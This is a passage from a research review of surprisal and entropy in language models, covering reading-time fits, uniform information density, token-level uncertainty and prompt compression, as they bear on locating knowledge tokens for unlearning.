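In earlier studies with smaller models, the models that predicted text best also predicted reading times best. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, showed that this reverses for larger models, with better text prediction going with worse prediction of reading times. They tested four versions of GPT-2, five of GPT-Neo and eight of OPT, with about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. One dataset had self-paced reading times from 181 people reading ten stories, and the other had eye movements from ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. For each model, they measured how much its surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading times.

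The smallest model in each family fit both datasets best, and the fit got steadily worse as the models got larger. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset, the exception being GPT-2 on the stories (p = 0.07).

Oh and Schuler then looked for the words responsible. The clearest cases were names, followed by other nouns and adjectives. Larger models increasingly underestimated how long people would take to read them. After "Elvis", a model can easily predict "Presley", but people spend extra time on names, probably because a name brings associations to mind. For the affected nouns and adjectives, average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest model of a family than in the smallest, a roughly fourfold rise in probability. For modal verbs such as "could" and "should", the difference was less than 1 bit. Oh and Schuler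 suggest that larger models predict such nouns and adjectives from extensive knowledge of particular subjects, learned from far more text than any person could read.

A later study, *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024), linked the effect to word frequency. It used four families of models and four sets of reading times, and divided the words into fifths by frequency. In all four datasets, the disadvantage of larger models was greatest for the rarest fifth.

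They also followed eight Pythia models through training. For the first 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, models of all sizes gave words similar surprisals, and learning rare words improved the fit to human readers. After that, the larger models kept getting better at rare words and the fit declined. Part of their advantage came from distant context. When the researchers limited the models to the last few dozen tokens or fewer, surprisal on rare words rose more for the larger models.

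The best fit may not always come at 2 billion tokens. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) trained small models under different settings, and the best fit came at very different points in training. On three of four reading datasets, it coincided with the rapid formation of specialised attention heads, the components that let a model use particular earlier tokens. When they changed training to suppress these heads, the fit declined less after its peak.

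Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer a different explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. An n-gram model predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. A bigram model, for example, uses only the preceding word. Readers' eyes usually leave a word in under 250 milliseconds, which Michaelov and Levy argue is too soon for the full meaning of the preceding text to affect how long they look at it. If reading speed depends mainly on simple local patterns, a model should predict reading speed less well once it has learned more complex patterns.

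Michaelov and Levy tested this on three families of models at many points in training, using eye-tracking data for short English passages and for a novel. The more closely a model's surprisals resembled those of a bigram model, the better they predicted how long people first looked at a word. This correlation was 0.97 or higher for every family on both datasets, but it doesn't show that bigram statistics cause the reading times. Michaelov and Levy don't claim that people ignore wider context, and they cite other work in which stronger models better predict different measures of language processing, such as the N400, an electrical response in the brain 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears.

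Brain imaging results are more mixed. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) applied the same 17 models to two sets of brain scans, one from 78 people listening to stories and one from small groups reading short passages. Surprisal from larger models predicted brain activity less well in both. When they averaged the responses across participants, the trend remained significant for the stories but not for the passages. They also note that other researchers got the opposite result using models' internal activations instead of surprisal. Larger models may therefore represent text in a more human-like way even though their surprisals are less human-like.

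The most recent evidence, from Chinese, shows that the reversal isn't universal. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, trained five models of different sizes from scratch on the same 30 billion tokens. They measured how much each model's surprisal improved predictions of reading time for three kinds of text. Higher numbers in the table mean a greater improvement in predicting total reading time. The numbers are comparable only within a row because the datasets differ in size.

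| Text | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Surprisal helped predict reading times in every case, but the largest model was the best for the novel and by far the worst for the encyclopedia-style passages. The n-gram explanation doesn't fully account for this. During training, the largest model's surprisals moved away from n-gram statistics by the same amount on the novel and the news reports, but its fit to total reading time fell from its peak by only 3% on the novel, compared with 24% on the news reports. Zhu and colleagues suspect that genre plays a part, but the study included only one novel, so they can't separate the effect of genre from that of the novel's other peculiarities.

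The claim that bigger models always predict reading times worse is therefore too strong. For locating knowledge, though, the reason for the worse fit in the English studies matters more than the fit itself. As models grew and trained for longer, the surprisal of names, technical nouns and other rare words fell, and these words often state facts.

### Surprisal belongs to a text and a reader

In the sentence "Doctors treat scurvy with vitamin C," one model might give "C" a probability of 0.9 and another 0.05. The surprisal is 0.15 bits for the first model and 4.3 bits for the second. A locator with a threshold of 2 bits would flag the token only with the second model's scores, although the sentence states the same medical fact in both cases.

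A technical term can thus have high surprisal under one model and low surprisal under another, so the choice of scoring model is part of the method. The model that will undergo unlearning may already predict the targeted facts easily. A smaller or less trained model would assign high surprisal to more of the specialised vocabulary, but also to harmless words that it hasn't learned to predict.

The results on model size suggest the problem may grow as models improve. If the surprisal of content words falls by more than 2 bits and that of modal verbs by less than 1, the gap between them narrows, and a surprisal-based locator depends on that gap. This is an inference, since none of these studies tried to locate knowledge. The 2-bit figure also comes from groups of words that Oh and Schuler chose because they drove the effect, so the change for nouns in general is probably smaller. Content words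 could still have higher surprisal than function words on average. But the models in that study are several years old and far weaker than current ones, and Lin and Schuler expect newer, larger models to fit human data substantially worse.

The reader who matters most for safety is a person who might misuse the text, and neither scoring model necessarily resembles that person. The reading studies offer little help because their participants mostly read stories, journalism and encyclopedia-style passages rather than technical instructions, and the studies measured reading speed, not what people could do afterwards.

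### Effort is not importance, truth or danger

Surprisal theory predicts how much effort a word takes to process. Shain and colleagues list causes of this effort besides surprisal, including how common a word is, whether it has appeared recently, and how far apart grammatically related words are.

The belief update in Levy's proof also concerns only which sentence the reader is looking at, not whether it is true. Someone who reads that a small egg takes fifty minutes to soft-boil will probably find "fifty" more surprising than "five", so the update is larger, but their beliefs about eggs may not change at all.

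The measure also gives no extra weight to differences that matter. In the sentence about the horse, working out the grammar accounts for 5.9 bits at "fell", and the reader learns only that a horse fell. A cook who already thinks there is a 50% chance that dark chocolate should be poured at 31 °C gets 1 bit from reading that temperature, but that information may determine whether the chocolate sets properly.

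Danger depends on what someone could do with the information, which the surprisal calculation does not include. A dangerous word and a harmless one with the same probability get the same score unless someone specifies a forbidden answer in advance, as Glukhov and colleagues did.

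## How information is spread along a text

Readers spend longer on improbable words, and speakers and writers may arrange their sentences to account for this. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, people who can express a message in several ways prefer one that avoids sharp peaks and troughs in surprisal. Jaeger (2010), in *Redundancy and Reduction*, limited the claim to cases where the grammar allows a choice and other things are equal.

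If writers flatten surprisal peaks, part of a fact's surprisal will end up on neighbouring words, and a method that looks for knowledge at the peaks will miss some of it. But the peaks that remain might be the places where new content made smoothing impossible.

### Why an even rate would be efficient

The idea was first developed for speech. In *The Smooth Signal Redundancy Hypothesis*, Aylett and Turk (2004) proposed that speakers shorten predictable syllables and lengthen unpredictable ones, which keeps the amount of information per second steadier. In *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction*, Levy and Jaeger (2007) extended the idea to grammar and gave two reasons why an even rate would be best.

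One account treats language as a noisy channel, which can carry only so much information per unit of time before errors set in. Speakers risk being misunderstood if they exceed that limit and waste time if they stay far below it, so the best strategy is to keep a steady rate close to the limit.

The other concerns effort. Suppose the effort a word takes grows faster than its surprisal. The total for an utterance of $N$ words with surprisals $s_1, \dots, s_N$ is then

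$$E = \sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n^{\,k} + cN, \qquad k > 1,\; c > 0.$$

For a fixed length and a fixed total surprisal, $E$ is smallest when every word has the same surprisal. The term $cN$ penalizes length. Without it, a speaker could keep reducing effort by spreading the message over more words. If $k$ is 1, every way of distributing the surprisal requires the same effort and this argument fails. The reading-time studies mostly point to a $k$ of about 1. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) found that values slightly above 1 often fitted reading times at least as well, but could never rule out 1. The noisy-channel argument doesn't depend on $k$.

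Researchers also need a measure of uniformity. The most common one is the variance of surprisal around a mean $\mu$, and another is the average squared change from one word to the next:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(s_n-\mu)^2, \qquad V_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}(s_n-s_{n-1})^2.$$

The three sequences below have the same total surprisal but different scores:

| Surprisal of three words, in bits | Total | $V$ | $V_{\text{local}}$ | $\sum s_n^2$ |
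|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 6 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 26 |
| 1, 5, 0 | 6 | 4.7 | 20.5 | 26 |

Meister and colleagues compared such measures by how well they predicted people's judgments of whether English sentences are acceptable. Less uniform sentences were less acceptable, and with neural language models a $k$ above 1 fitted the judgments significantly better than a $k$ of 1. Variance around the average for the whole language improved the prediction about three times as much as variance around the sentence's own average in one dataset, and about one and a half times as much in the other. Word-to-word change did worse than either. If there is a pressure towards uniformity, it seems to bring words with extreme surprisal closer to the average for the language, without requiring surprisal to be even within each sentence.

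### When speakers have a choice

English speakers can say "How big is the family you cook for?" or "How big is the family that you cook for?" In the shorter version, "you" both announces a relative clause and begins its content. Levy and Jaeger split its surprisal accordingly:

$$-\log_2 p(\text{you} \mid \text{context}) = -\log_2 p(\text{clause} \mid \text{context}) - \log_2 p(\text{you} \mid \text{clause, context}).$$

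Suppose a relative clause starts at this point with probability 1/8, and a quarter of such clauses begin with "you". Without "that", the word "you" has a surprisal of 5 bits. If the speaker includes "that", it has a surprisal of about 3 bits and "you" has 2. A locator with a threshold of 4 bits would flag "you" in the first version and nothing in the second, although the two questions mean the same thing.

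To see whether speakers use "that" in this way, Levy and Jaeger took 3,452 relative clauses from recordings of spontaneous American speech. They estimated how surprising each clause's first word would be without "that", using a model trained on transcripts from which they had deleted every optional "that". Otherwise, the usual presence of "that" would itself have made the next word look improbable without it. Speakers included "that" more often when the first word would have had high surprisal. In a second analysis, the clause's predictability still helped explain their choices after controls for clause length, speech rate, hesitations and other factors.

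Later researchers applied the hypothesis to many other omissions. *The Role of UID for the Usage of Verb Phrase Ellipsis* (2021) lists several, including case markers in Japanese, the words for "the" and "a" in German newspapers, and subjects before the verb in Russian. Speakers also choose short forms such as "math" over "mathematics" more often when the context makes the word predictable, according to earlier work cited in *Uniform Information Density and Syntactic Reduction* (Hao and Kaiser, 2025).

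*Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices* (Juzek, 2024) ran a broader test on 936 pairs of English sentences covering nine constructions. One sentence in each pair came from a corpus and the other was a constructed alternative, such as "Maybe we can send some to you" for "Maybe we can send you some". Choosing the sentence that spread information more uniformly was a poor way to predict which one came from the corpus. Juzek also points to negative results for word order in Hindi and optional classifiers in Mandarin. Published studies in favour of the hypothesis outnumber mixed and negative ones by more than three to one, but this ratio probably overstates the support because researchers are less likely to publish negative results.

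Speakers thus seem to smooth surprisal in some constructions but not to follow a general rule. In the best-supported cases, the surprisal they shift is about grammar. The word "that" signals an upcoming clause but gives no information about the family or the cooking.

### Word order moves the peaks

Word order can affect content words more directly. *A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order* (Clark, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy language with four equally likely strings: aw, ax, by and bz. Each symbol has a surprisal of 1 bit. Reversing every string, to wa, xa, yb and zb, keeps the total at 2 bits per string but puts all of it on the first symbol, because that symbol now determines the second.

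Similarly, "Canberra" is harder to predict in "Canberra is the capital of Australia", where almost any word could come first, than in "The capital of Australia is Canberra", where the five words before it narrow the options. A locator could therefore score the same word very differently in two statements of the same fact.

Clark and colleagues asked whether real languages use word orders that spread surprisal evenly. They took Wikipedia text in ten languages, with about 20 million words of training text for each, rearranged the sentences according to artificial grammars, and trained a separate model on each version. Reversed sentences are an especially informative comparison because reversal loses no information and average surprisal stayed almost the same. The real order had lower surprisal variance than the reversed order in eight of the ten languages, all except Turkish and Hindi. The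 only artificial order that consistently matched or beat the real ones sorted the words of each sentence from most to least frequent, which makes many different sentences identical and would be useless for communication.

These results are consistent with a pressure towards uniformity, but information density still varied considerably within real sentences. Grammar and the need to be understood limit how evenly any speaker can spread information.

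### From the first sentence to the last

If writers keep an even rate across a whole document, a word in the tenth sentence should be about as hard to predict as one in the first, for a reader who remembers everything in between. Genzel and Charniak (2002) proposed this in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*. Their models could not make use of earlier sentences, so they tested the idea indirectly. Let $X$ be a word, $L$ the words before it in its own sentence, and $C$ all the earlier sentences. Then

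$$H(X \mid C, L) = H(X \mid L) - I(X; C \mid L).$$

The last term is how much the earlier sentences help to predict the word, and it should grow as the text goes on. If the left side stays constant, $H(X \mid L)$ must grow too, so later sentences should be harder to predict out of context. Genzel and Charniak found this pattern in *Wall Street Journal* articles with three different estimation methods.

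They also separated the results by part of speech, which bears on whether surprisal peaks mark content. Over the first ten sentences, out-of-context entropy was between 8 and 9.5 bits for nouns, between 9.5 and 11 for verbs, around 5 for prepositions, and around 4 for determiners such as "the". Content words had about twice the entropy of these function words. But verbs had higher entropy than nouns, although the answer to a question about an author's genre or birthplace is usually a noun. When the model gave extra probability to words that had already appeared in the article, nouns became much easier to predict, verbs slightly easier, and prepositions and determiners no easier. A noun with high surprisal at its first mention may therefore not have high surprisal when the text repeats it.

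Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, point out that the rise in out-of-context entropy is necessary for constancy but doesn't prove it. They measured surprisal with GPT-2, which can use the preceding text of an article, on *New York Times* articles, web news written after GPT-2's training and an Arabic newspaper. A simple three-word model reproduced the original rise in all three collections. With the GPT-2 models, average surprisal dropped sharply at the start of the articles, then kept falling slowly in the *Times*, rose and levelled off in the web news, and rose slowly before falling again in the Arabic articles.

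They found no clear support for constancy, but they don't think this refutes the wider hypothesis, because people forget some of what they have read, while a language model retains everything in its context. A locator relies on the model's own surprisal, so a single threshold for a whole article would flag more tokens near the beginning, where the model has little context. Including the title made the first words of an article noticeably easier to predict, but the difference was marginal after 100 words.

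Some of the remaining rise and fall in surprisal follows the structure of the argument. Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*, call the sequence of surprisals along a text its information contour. They used 347 *Wall Street Journal* articles and 256 Spanish documents by specialists in fields such as astrophysics and law. Linguists had already divided these texts into nested units, roughly clauses and groups of clauses, linked by relations such as consequence and elaboration. Tsipidi and colleagues tested whether a token's place in these units helped predict its surprisal beyond what its length and the previous token's surprisal already predicted.

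The text's structure helped predict surprisal in both languages, and the nested units predicted it better than paragraphs and sentences did. But structure accounted for only a small part of the fluctuation. Tsipidi and colleagues suggest other causes, including a writer's wish to keep readers interested, repetition that helps readers absorb dense material, and stylistic conventions. Any of these could produce a peak at a point in the text that contains no fact someone might want to remove.

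### Scientific prose, clinical notes and missing steps

None of the studies in this section measured hazardous text. Most used news, encyclopedia articles or conversation, whereas hazardous knowledge is more likely to appear in technical writing for readers who share the writer's background.

Scientific English has adapted to such readers over time. *Toward an Optimal Code for Communication* (Degaetano-Ortlieb and Teich, 2019) traces this change from the mid-seventeenth to the late nineteenth century, mainly through publications of the Royal Society. As the sciences specialised, their vocabulary expanded and their grammar became more conventional. On this account, scientific English became an efficient code for specialists, who know what to expect from it. Such prose probably has fewer surprisal peaks for a specialist, or for a model trained on large amounts of scientific text, than for a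 beginner.

Clinical notes are a less polished kind of professional writing. In *Content Reduction, Surprisal and Information Density Estimation for Long Documents*, Ji, Sun and Marttinen (2023) trained a system to pick out the words in hospital notes that mattered most for assigning diagnosis and procedure codes. The system cut the average note from about 1,900 words to about 250. Coding accuracy fell much more when they weakened the selected words in the system's input than when they weakened the others, so the selection had captured much of the relevant content.

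The shortened notes tended to have lower average surprisal than the originals. This is weak evidence against the idea that important words are the surprising ones, because Ji and colleagues measured the selected words as a new text, not in their original context. They also cite an analysis that found 46% of the text in clinical notes was copied and another 36% imported. Important information that appears a second time in the same note will usually have low surprisal.

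Writers of instructions also often leave out what they expect readers to know. *Predictable Words Are More Likely to Be Omitted in Fragments* (2021) reports this for individual words in incomplete utterances. Writers can omit whole steps too. *Modeling Semantic Expectation* (2017) notes that ordinary texts usually mention only a few points in a routine and rely on the reader to infer the rest. In *InScript* (2017), a collection of short accounts of everyday activities, more than a third of the people who described a flight mentioned fastening their seat belts, but nobody mentioned unfastening them. Passengers do both equally often, so predictability can't be the only reason for the omission. How prominent an event is in people's minds probably matters too.

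Readers fill these gaps easily. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) describes a 1979 experiment in which people read a story about a routine activity and later recalled steps the story never mentioned.

Omission can both hinder and help token selection. If a cake recipe leaves out turning on the oven, it has no token for that step for a locator to find, yet a model that has learned the step from other recipes can still supply it. But if writers leave out what their readers can predict, the remaining steps should contain a higher share of new information. How much higher depends on the intended reader, because manuals for beginners include steps that research papers omit. The studies of routines don't settle how this affects surprisal, since they recorded which events people mentioned or remembered, not how predictable each word was.

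### Do the remaining peaks mark new content?

A more direct way to find out is to give a model the content in advance and see which peaks disappear. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) did roughly this with pictures. The researchers took 213,677 pairs of images and captions in 30 languages and compared the surprisal of each word with and without the image. One of their examples is the caption "A polar bear is swimming":

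| Word | Surprisal from text alone | Surprisal with the image |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.34 | 10.45 |
| polar | 7.87 | 0.49 |
| bear | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.98 | 1.43 |
| swimming | 2.95 | 0.39 |

The peak at "polar" marked new content, because it almost vanished when the model was given the image of the animal. But the highest peak was at "A", which does not describe the scene, and its surprisal remained when the image was available. "Bear" had almost no surprisal even without the image, because "polar" had already made it predictable. A locator that flagged every word above 5 bits would select "A" and "polar" and miss "bear" and "swimming".

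Across the whole collection, images generally lowered the surprisal of content words more than that of function words, as expected if part of that surprisal came from what the caption described. They also reduced the variance of surprisal in every language except Telugu. But surprisal became more uneven relative to its average, because the average fell by a larger proportion than the spread. In the example, the average dropped from 4.4 to 2.6 bits while the spread hardly changed. Whether context makes a caption "more uniform" therefore depends on whether uniformity is measured by variance or by spread relative to the average.

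In some captions, the image increased the variance. Names, numerals and adjectives contributed most, and their surprisal usually rose too. This slightly favours a peak-based locator, since names and numbers often state facts. But the researchers suspect that part of the effect arises because the models recognise objects better than their attributes.

The same study used illustrated stories in 13 languages to compare how much a picture and the preceding text smooth surprisal. The preceding text smoothed it more, and both had their strongest effect at the beginnings of sentences and paragraphs. Many of the peaks in isolated passages therefore occur where a new sentence or paragraph begins, regardless of its content. Developers often cut forget documents into short passages for unlearning, which removes the context that would have lowered those peaks.

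On balance, the evidence suggests that some surprisal peaks survive smoothing and mark new content. Speakers prefer to spread information evenly, but only weakly and inconsistently, and this preference most clearly affects optional function words. Real text still has large peaks, and some of them depend on content that the reader could not have known. But the peaks also depend on word order, position in the document and what the model has already read, and a fact of several words may have only one peak. None of these studies labelled which tokens carried a particular piece of knowledge, so they don't show what share of the peaks a locator would get right.

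## Why an improbable word need not carry knowledge

A word can be improbable because the writer changed the subject, chose one of several synonyms or made a typo. Some surprisal peaks mark new content, but flagging every peak is useful only if most of them do.

### Four sources of uncertainty in one sentence

Consider the sentence "The lighthouse is large and was built in 1874." A language model could be uncertain at several positions, for different reasons:

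| Source of uncertainty | Word in the sentence | What could have appeared instead |
|---|---|---|
| Which fact is true | "1874" | "1871", "1902" |
| Which topic comes next | "built" | "painted", "sold" |
| Which wording the writer prefers | "large" | "big" |
| Noise | "lighthuose", if the writer mistypes | "lighthouse" |

A reader who already knew everything about this lighthouse could predict the year once the sentence reached "built in", but not whether the writer would mention the building's age or its owner, or would prefer "large" to "big". Knowledge about lighthouses doesn't remove that uncertainty, so high surprisal at those words is no sign that they carry such knowledge. The same goes for typing errors, broken formatting and random strings, which are common in text from the web. They may be one reason why some tokens in the *Rho-1* study kept a high loss throughout training.

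Surprisal combines all of these into one number, and several can affect the same word. Suppose that after "The lighthouse is" a model gives "large" a probability of 0.2, "big" 0.2 and "small" 0.1, and divides the remaining 0.5 among words on other topics, such as "white" and "closed". "Large" then has a surprisal of 2.3 bits, even though the model gives an 80% probability that the sentence, if it mentions size, will describe the lighthouse as large.

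### Uncertainty about the claim alone

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this kind of calculation into a score. They wanted to find false statements in text that models generate. A model that is unsure of someone's graduation year may well get it wrong, whereas a model choosing between "art" and "painting" will probably be right either way. Their score, claim-conditioned probability, therefore ignores uncertainty about topic and wording:

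$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P_{\text{meaning}}}{P_{\text{type}}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{meaning}}$ is the total probability of all words that would make the same claim, and $P_{\text{type}}$ is the total for all words that would make a claim of the same type, whether or not they agree. For "large" these are 0.4 and 0.5, so the score is 0.8. If each meaning belongs to only one type of claim, as Fadeeva and colleagues assume, the surprisal of a word $w$ splits into three parts:

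$$-\log_2 p(w) = \underbrace{-\log_2 P_{\text{type}}}_{\text{topic}} \; \underbrace{-\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{meaning}}}{P_{\text{type}}}}_{\text{claim}} \; \underbrace{-\log_2 \frac{p(w)}{P_{\text{meaning}}}}_{\text{wording}}.$$

For "large", topic and wording contribute 1 bit each, and the claim about size contributes only 0.3 bits.

To sort real words into these groups, the researchers took a model's ten most probable candidates at each position and put each one into the sentence. A second model compared the new sentence with the original. If the new sentence implied the original, the candidate counted as having the same meaning. If it contradicted the original, the candidate counted as a different claim of the same type. If it did neither, they dropped the candidate as belonging to another topic. They also treated every word on a standard list of function words as certain. Without that rule,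 the score's AUROC in the test below fell from 0.66 to 0.63.

For the test, several models wrote biographies of 100 famous people. GPT-4 split the biographies into single claims, and an automatic checker compared the English claims with Wikipedia. AUROC is the chance that a random unsupported claim gets a higher uncertainty score than a random supported one. For the four models that wrote in English, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 with claim-conditioned probability and from 0.53 to 0.63 with the highest token entropy in the claim. Claim-conditioned probability did better for all four models, though the error margins overlapped for three. On 100 claims that people had checked by hand, the AUROC was 0.78 with claim-conditioned probability and 0.69 with highest token entropy. In one biography of Madonna, claim-conditioned probability flagged a wrong number of awards, while a score based on plain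 probability flagged a true claim.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 16 models and four languages. In one example, a product description gives a price. After "$1," the model may split its probability between "699" and "499", which contradict each other. After the price and the word "with", it may split its probability between "an" and "the", which makes no difference to the facts. The method estimates whether two candidates contradict each other from the tokens that usually appear next to them on Wikipedia, because words that can replace each other tend to have the same neighbours. Scores based only on entropy or probability again did worse than both this method and claim-conditioned probability.

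Dentan and colleagues' results also show that entropy contains much of the useful signal. They compared versions of their score by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across thresholds. With one typical setting, the score reached 0.452 with the probabilities alone, 0.404 with the contradictions alone, and 0.476 with both, so taking meaning into account improved on entropy only modestly.

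Both studies looked for errors, which is a different task from finding knowledge tokens. A model can be quite certain of a dangerous fact, and claim-conditioned probability would then rate it as safe to ignore. The studies do show that ordinary entropy includes uncertainty unrelated to the facts, which makes it measurably worse at a task that depends on them.

### Where models are uncertain when they reason

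Research on mathematical reasoning describes high-entropy tokens in more detail. Models that solve hard problems usually write out long chains of steps first, and developers train them by rewarding correct final answers. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied which tokens matter in that training. They had Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, answer questions from a mathematics competition, and calculated the entropy at each position in more than a million tokens of its output.

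Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model gave nearly all the probability to one option. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is about 1 bit if the logarithms are natural. The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that link one step to the next, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose" and "define". The tokens with the lowest averages tended to be word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

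Wang, Yu and colleagues call these linking words "forking tokens" because they can send the solution in different directions. When the researchers made the model choose more predictably at these positions, its scores fell much more than when they did the same elsewhere. Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as training on all of them for the 8-billion-parameter model, and better for larger ones. But "however" and "suppose" are useful in reasoning about any subject, so if a developer applied an entropy-weighted unlearning update to text like this, much of the weight would go to general reasoning words.

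To reduce noise, the researchers limited the list to tokens that appeared more than 100 times, which probably excluded most names and unusual terms. The results therefore show that common linking words have high entropy, but not how they compare with rare words that state facts.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well entropy picks out planning tokens, which belong to phrases that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach". To find these phrases, they grouped sequences of three to five words by meaning and kept the groups that occurred in the most solutions. They then compared the planning tokens with the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy.

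More than half of the planning tokens were in that high-entropy group (recall), but they made up less than 10% of it (precision). Many of the other high-entropy tokens reflected different ways of phrasing the same step. Precision was low partly because planning tokens are rare. The two figures imply that they made up less than 6% of the text, so even a fairly good locator would have produced many false alarms. The list of planning phrases was also incomplete, so the true precision may be somewhat higher.

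A token's entropy can also be high because the candidates are nearly the same word. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) give the example of a position where the main candidates were "company" and "company's". The model they studied had to decide whether two numbers in financial documents referred to the same fact. To find out which token choices changed its answer, they took the five highest-entropy positions in each response, tried three alternative tokens at each, and had the model write ten continuations from each alternative. They counted a position as a real fork only if, for at least one alternative, more than half the continuations reached a different final answer.

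In one illustration, the real forks included the choices between "2024" and "2023" and between "different" and "consistent", so some high-entropy tokens do determine what a text claims. The evidence about near-synonyms is a case study rather than a count, so it doesn't show how many false alarms they cause. But to confirm that a token mattered, the researchers had to change it and see what happened, because its entropy alone was not enough evidence.

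There is a mathematical reason for this. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, asked how much the next token $X$ can reveal about whether the final answer will be correct. If $R$ is that outcome, the average amount of information is the entropy of $X$ minus the entropy that would remain for someone who already knew $R$:

$$I(X; R) = H(X) - H(X \mid R) \le H(X).$$

The inequality holds because the remaining entropy can't be negative. Like the limit that surprisal sets on a belief update, it is only an upper bound, so a low-entropy token can't reveal much on average, but a high-entropy token may reveal a lot or nothing. If a writer tosses a coin to choose between "large" and "big", the word has 1 bit of entropy but reveals nothing new about the lighthouse, whose size was already settled. The same inequality applies if $R$ is a fact about the world instead of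 the outcome of a calculation.

He and colleagues also trained a model only on the low-entropy tokens of its correct answers. It needed 5.5 times as many steps to reach a given average score as when they used the high-entropy tokens. This is consistent with the idea that low-entropy tokens contribute little, at least to learning to reason.

All of this evidence comes from text that the models wrote, whereas a forget set usually consists of text written by people. A model generates words from its own probabilities, so it rarely produces one with a very low probability. Human text contains more such words. Some state facts that were not in the model's training data, which would raise the share of knowledge tokens at high surprisal, while others are typing errors or unusual phrasings, which would lower it. Competition mathematics also contains few facts about the world, so there is no reason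 to expect the 10% figure to apply to a document about chemistry or computer security.

### Prompt compression as a test

Long documents take a lot of compute to process, so researchers have tried using surprisal to shorten human text by deleting what a model doesn't need. This task, called prompt compression, indirectly tests whether surprising text carries the knowledge. If it does, a model given only the surprising parts should still be able to answer questions about the document.

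The test should favour surprisal. Deleting an easily predicted passage does little harm, even if it states an important fact, because the model that reads the shortened text can often fill it in. Li, Dong and colleagues (2023) based their Selective Context method on this idea in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*. A small model calculates the surprisal of every token. The program adds up the scores within each noun phrase, ranks the phrases and remaining tokens, and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. It handles each sentence separately because the researchers had noticed that models tend to give lower surprisal to later text.

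They tested it on scientific papers, news articles and conversations with ChatGPT. For each task, they compared the answer a model gave after reading the shortened text with the answer it gave after reading everything. One of their measures, ROUGE-1, is based on how many words the two answers share:

| Share of the content deleted | Random deletion | Selective Context |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
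| 50% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Selective Context did better than random deletion at every level, so surprisal contains some information about what matters. But its lead almost disappeared when 80% of the content was deleted. If the most surprising phrases had carried most of the knowledge, keeping them should have helped a great deal at that level. In a manual check of question answering, GPT-3.5 declined to answer 4 of 200 questions with half the content deleted and 27 with 80% deleted.

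One of their examples suggests that a preposition can have high surprisal because it settles which topic comes next. The introduction to a machine learning paper describes models that must learn "how to perform multiple tasks across different environments over their lifetime". After filtering, only "how", "across" and "over" remained from this phrase. The writer could have continued the sentence in many ways at those points, so these words had high surprisal. Once "across" was in place, "different environments" was presumably predictable enough for the filter to remove it.

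Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMLingua-2* that entropy is a poor guide to which words to keep. It was not designed to measure what a reader will need, and a model that predicts the next token calculates it only from the preceding text, although later text may show that a word is important. They instead trained a classifier to predict whether each word should be kept or discarded, using the text on both sides of it. The training labels came from transcripts of public meetings that GPT-4 had shortened by deleting words, without changing or adding any.

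They compared the classifier with Selective Context and LLMLingua, an earlier method that also relies on surprisal but distributes the cuts differently. The next table gives question-answering scores on meeting transcripts and LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. On the transcripts, the surprisal-based methods kept about 1,200 of 3,000 tokens and the classifier kept 970. On LongBench, all three methods kept slightly under 2,000 tokens, from prompts averaging about 10,300.

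| What the model received | Meeting transcripts | LongBench, single document | LongBench, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.8 | 39.7 | 38.7 |
| Selective Context | 66.3 | 16.2 | 34.8 |
| LLMLingua | 67.5 | 22.4 | 32.1 |
| LLMLingua-2 (classifier) | 86.9 | 29.8 | 33.1 |
| No document | not tested | 15.6 | 31.3 |

On the transcripts, the classifier almost matched the full text, while both surprisal-based methods lost about 20 points. LongBench is a fairer test, because the classifier had been trained on other transcripts from the same collection. With single documents, Selective Context scored 16.2, hardly better than the 15.6 the model scored without seeing the document. With several documents, it did slightly better than the classifier, but the full text itself added only about 7 points there, so these scores are weak evidence about any method.

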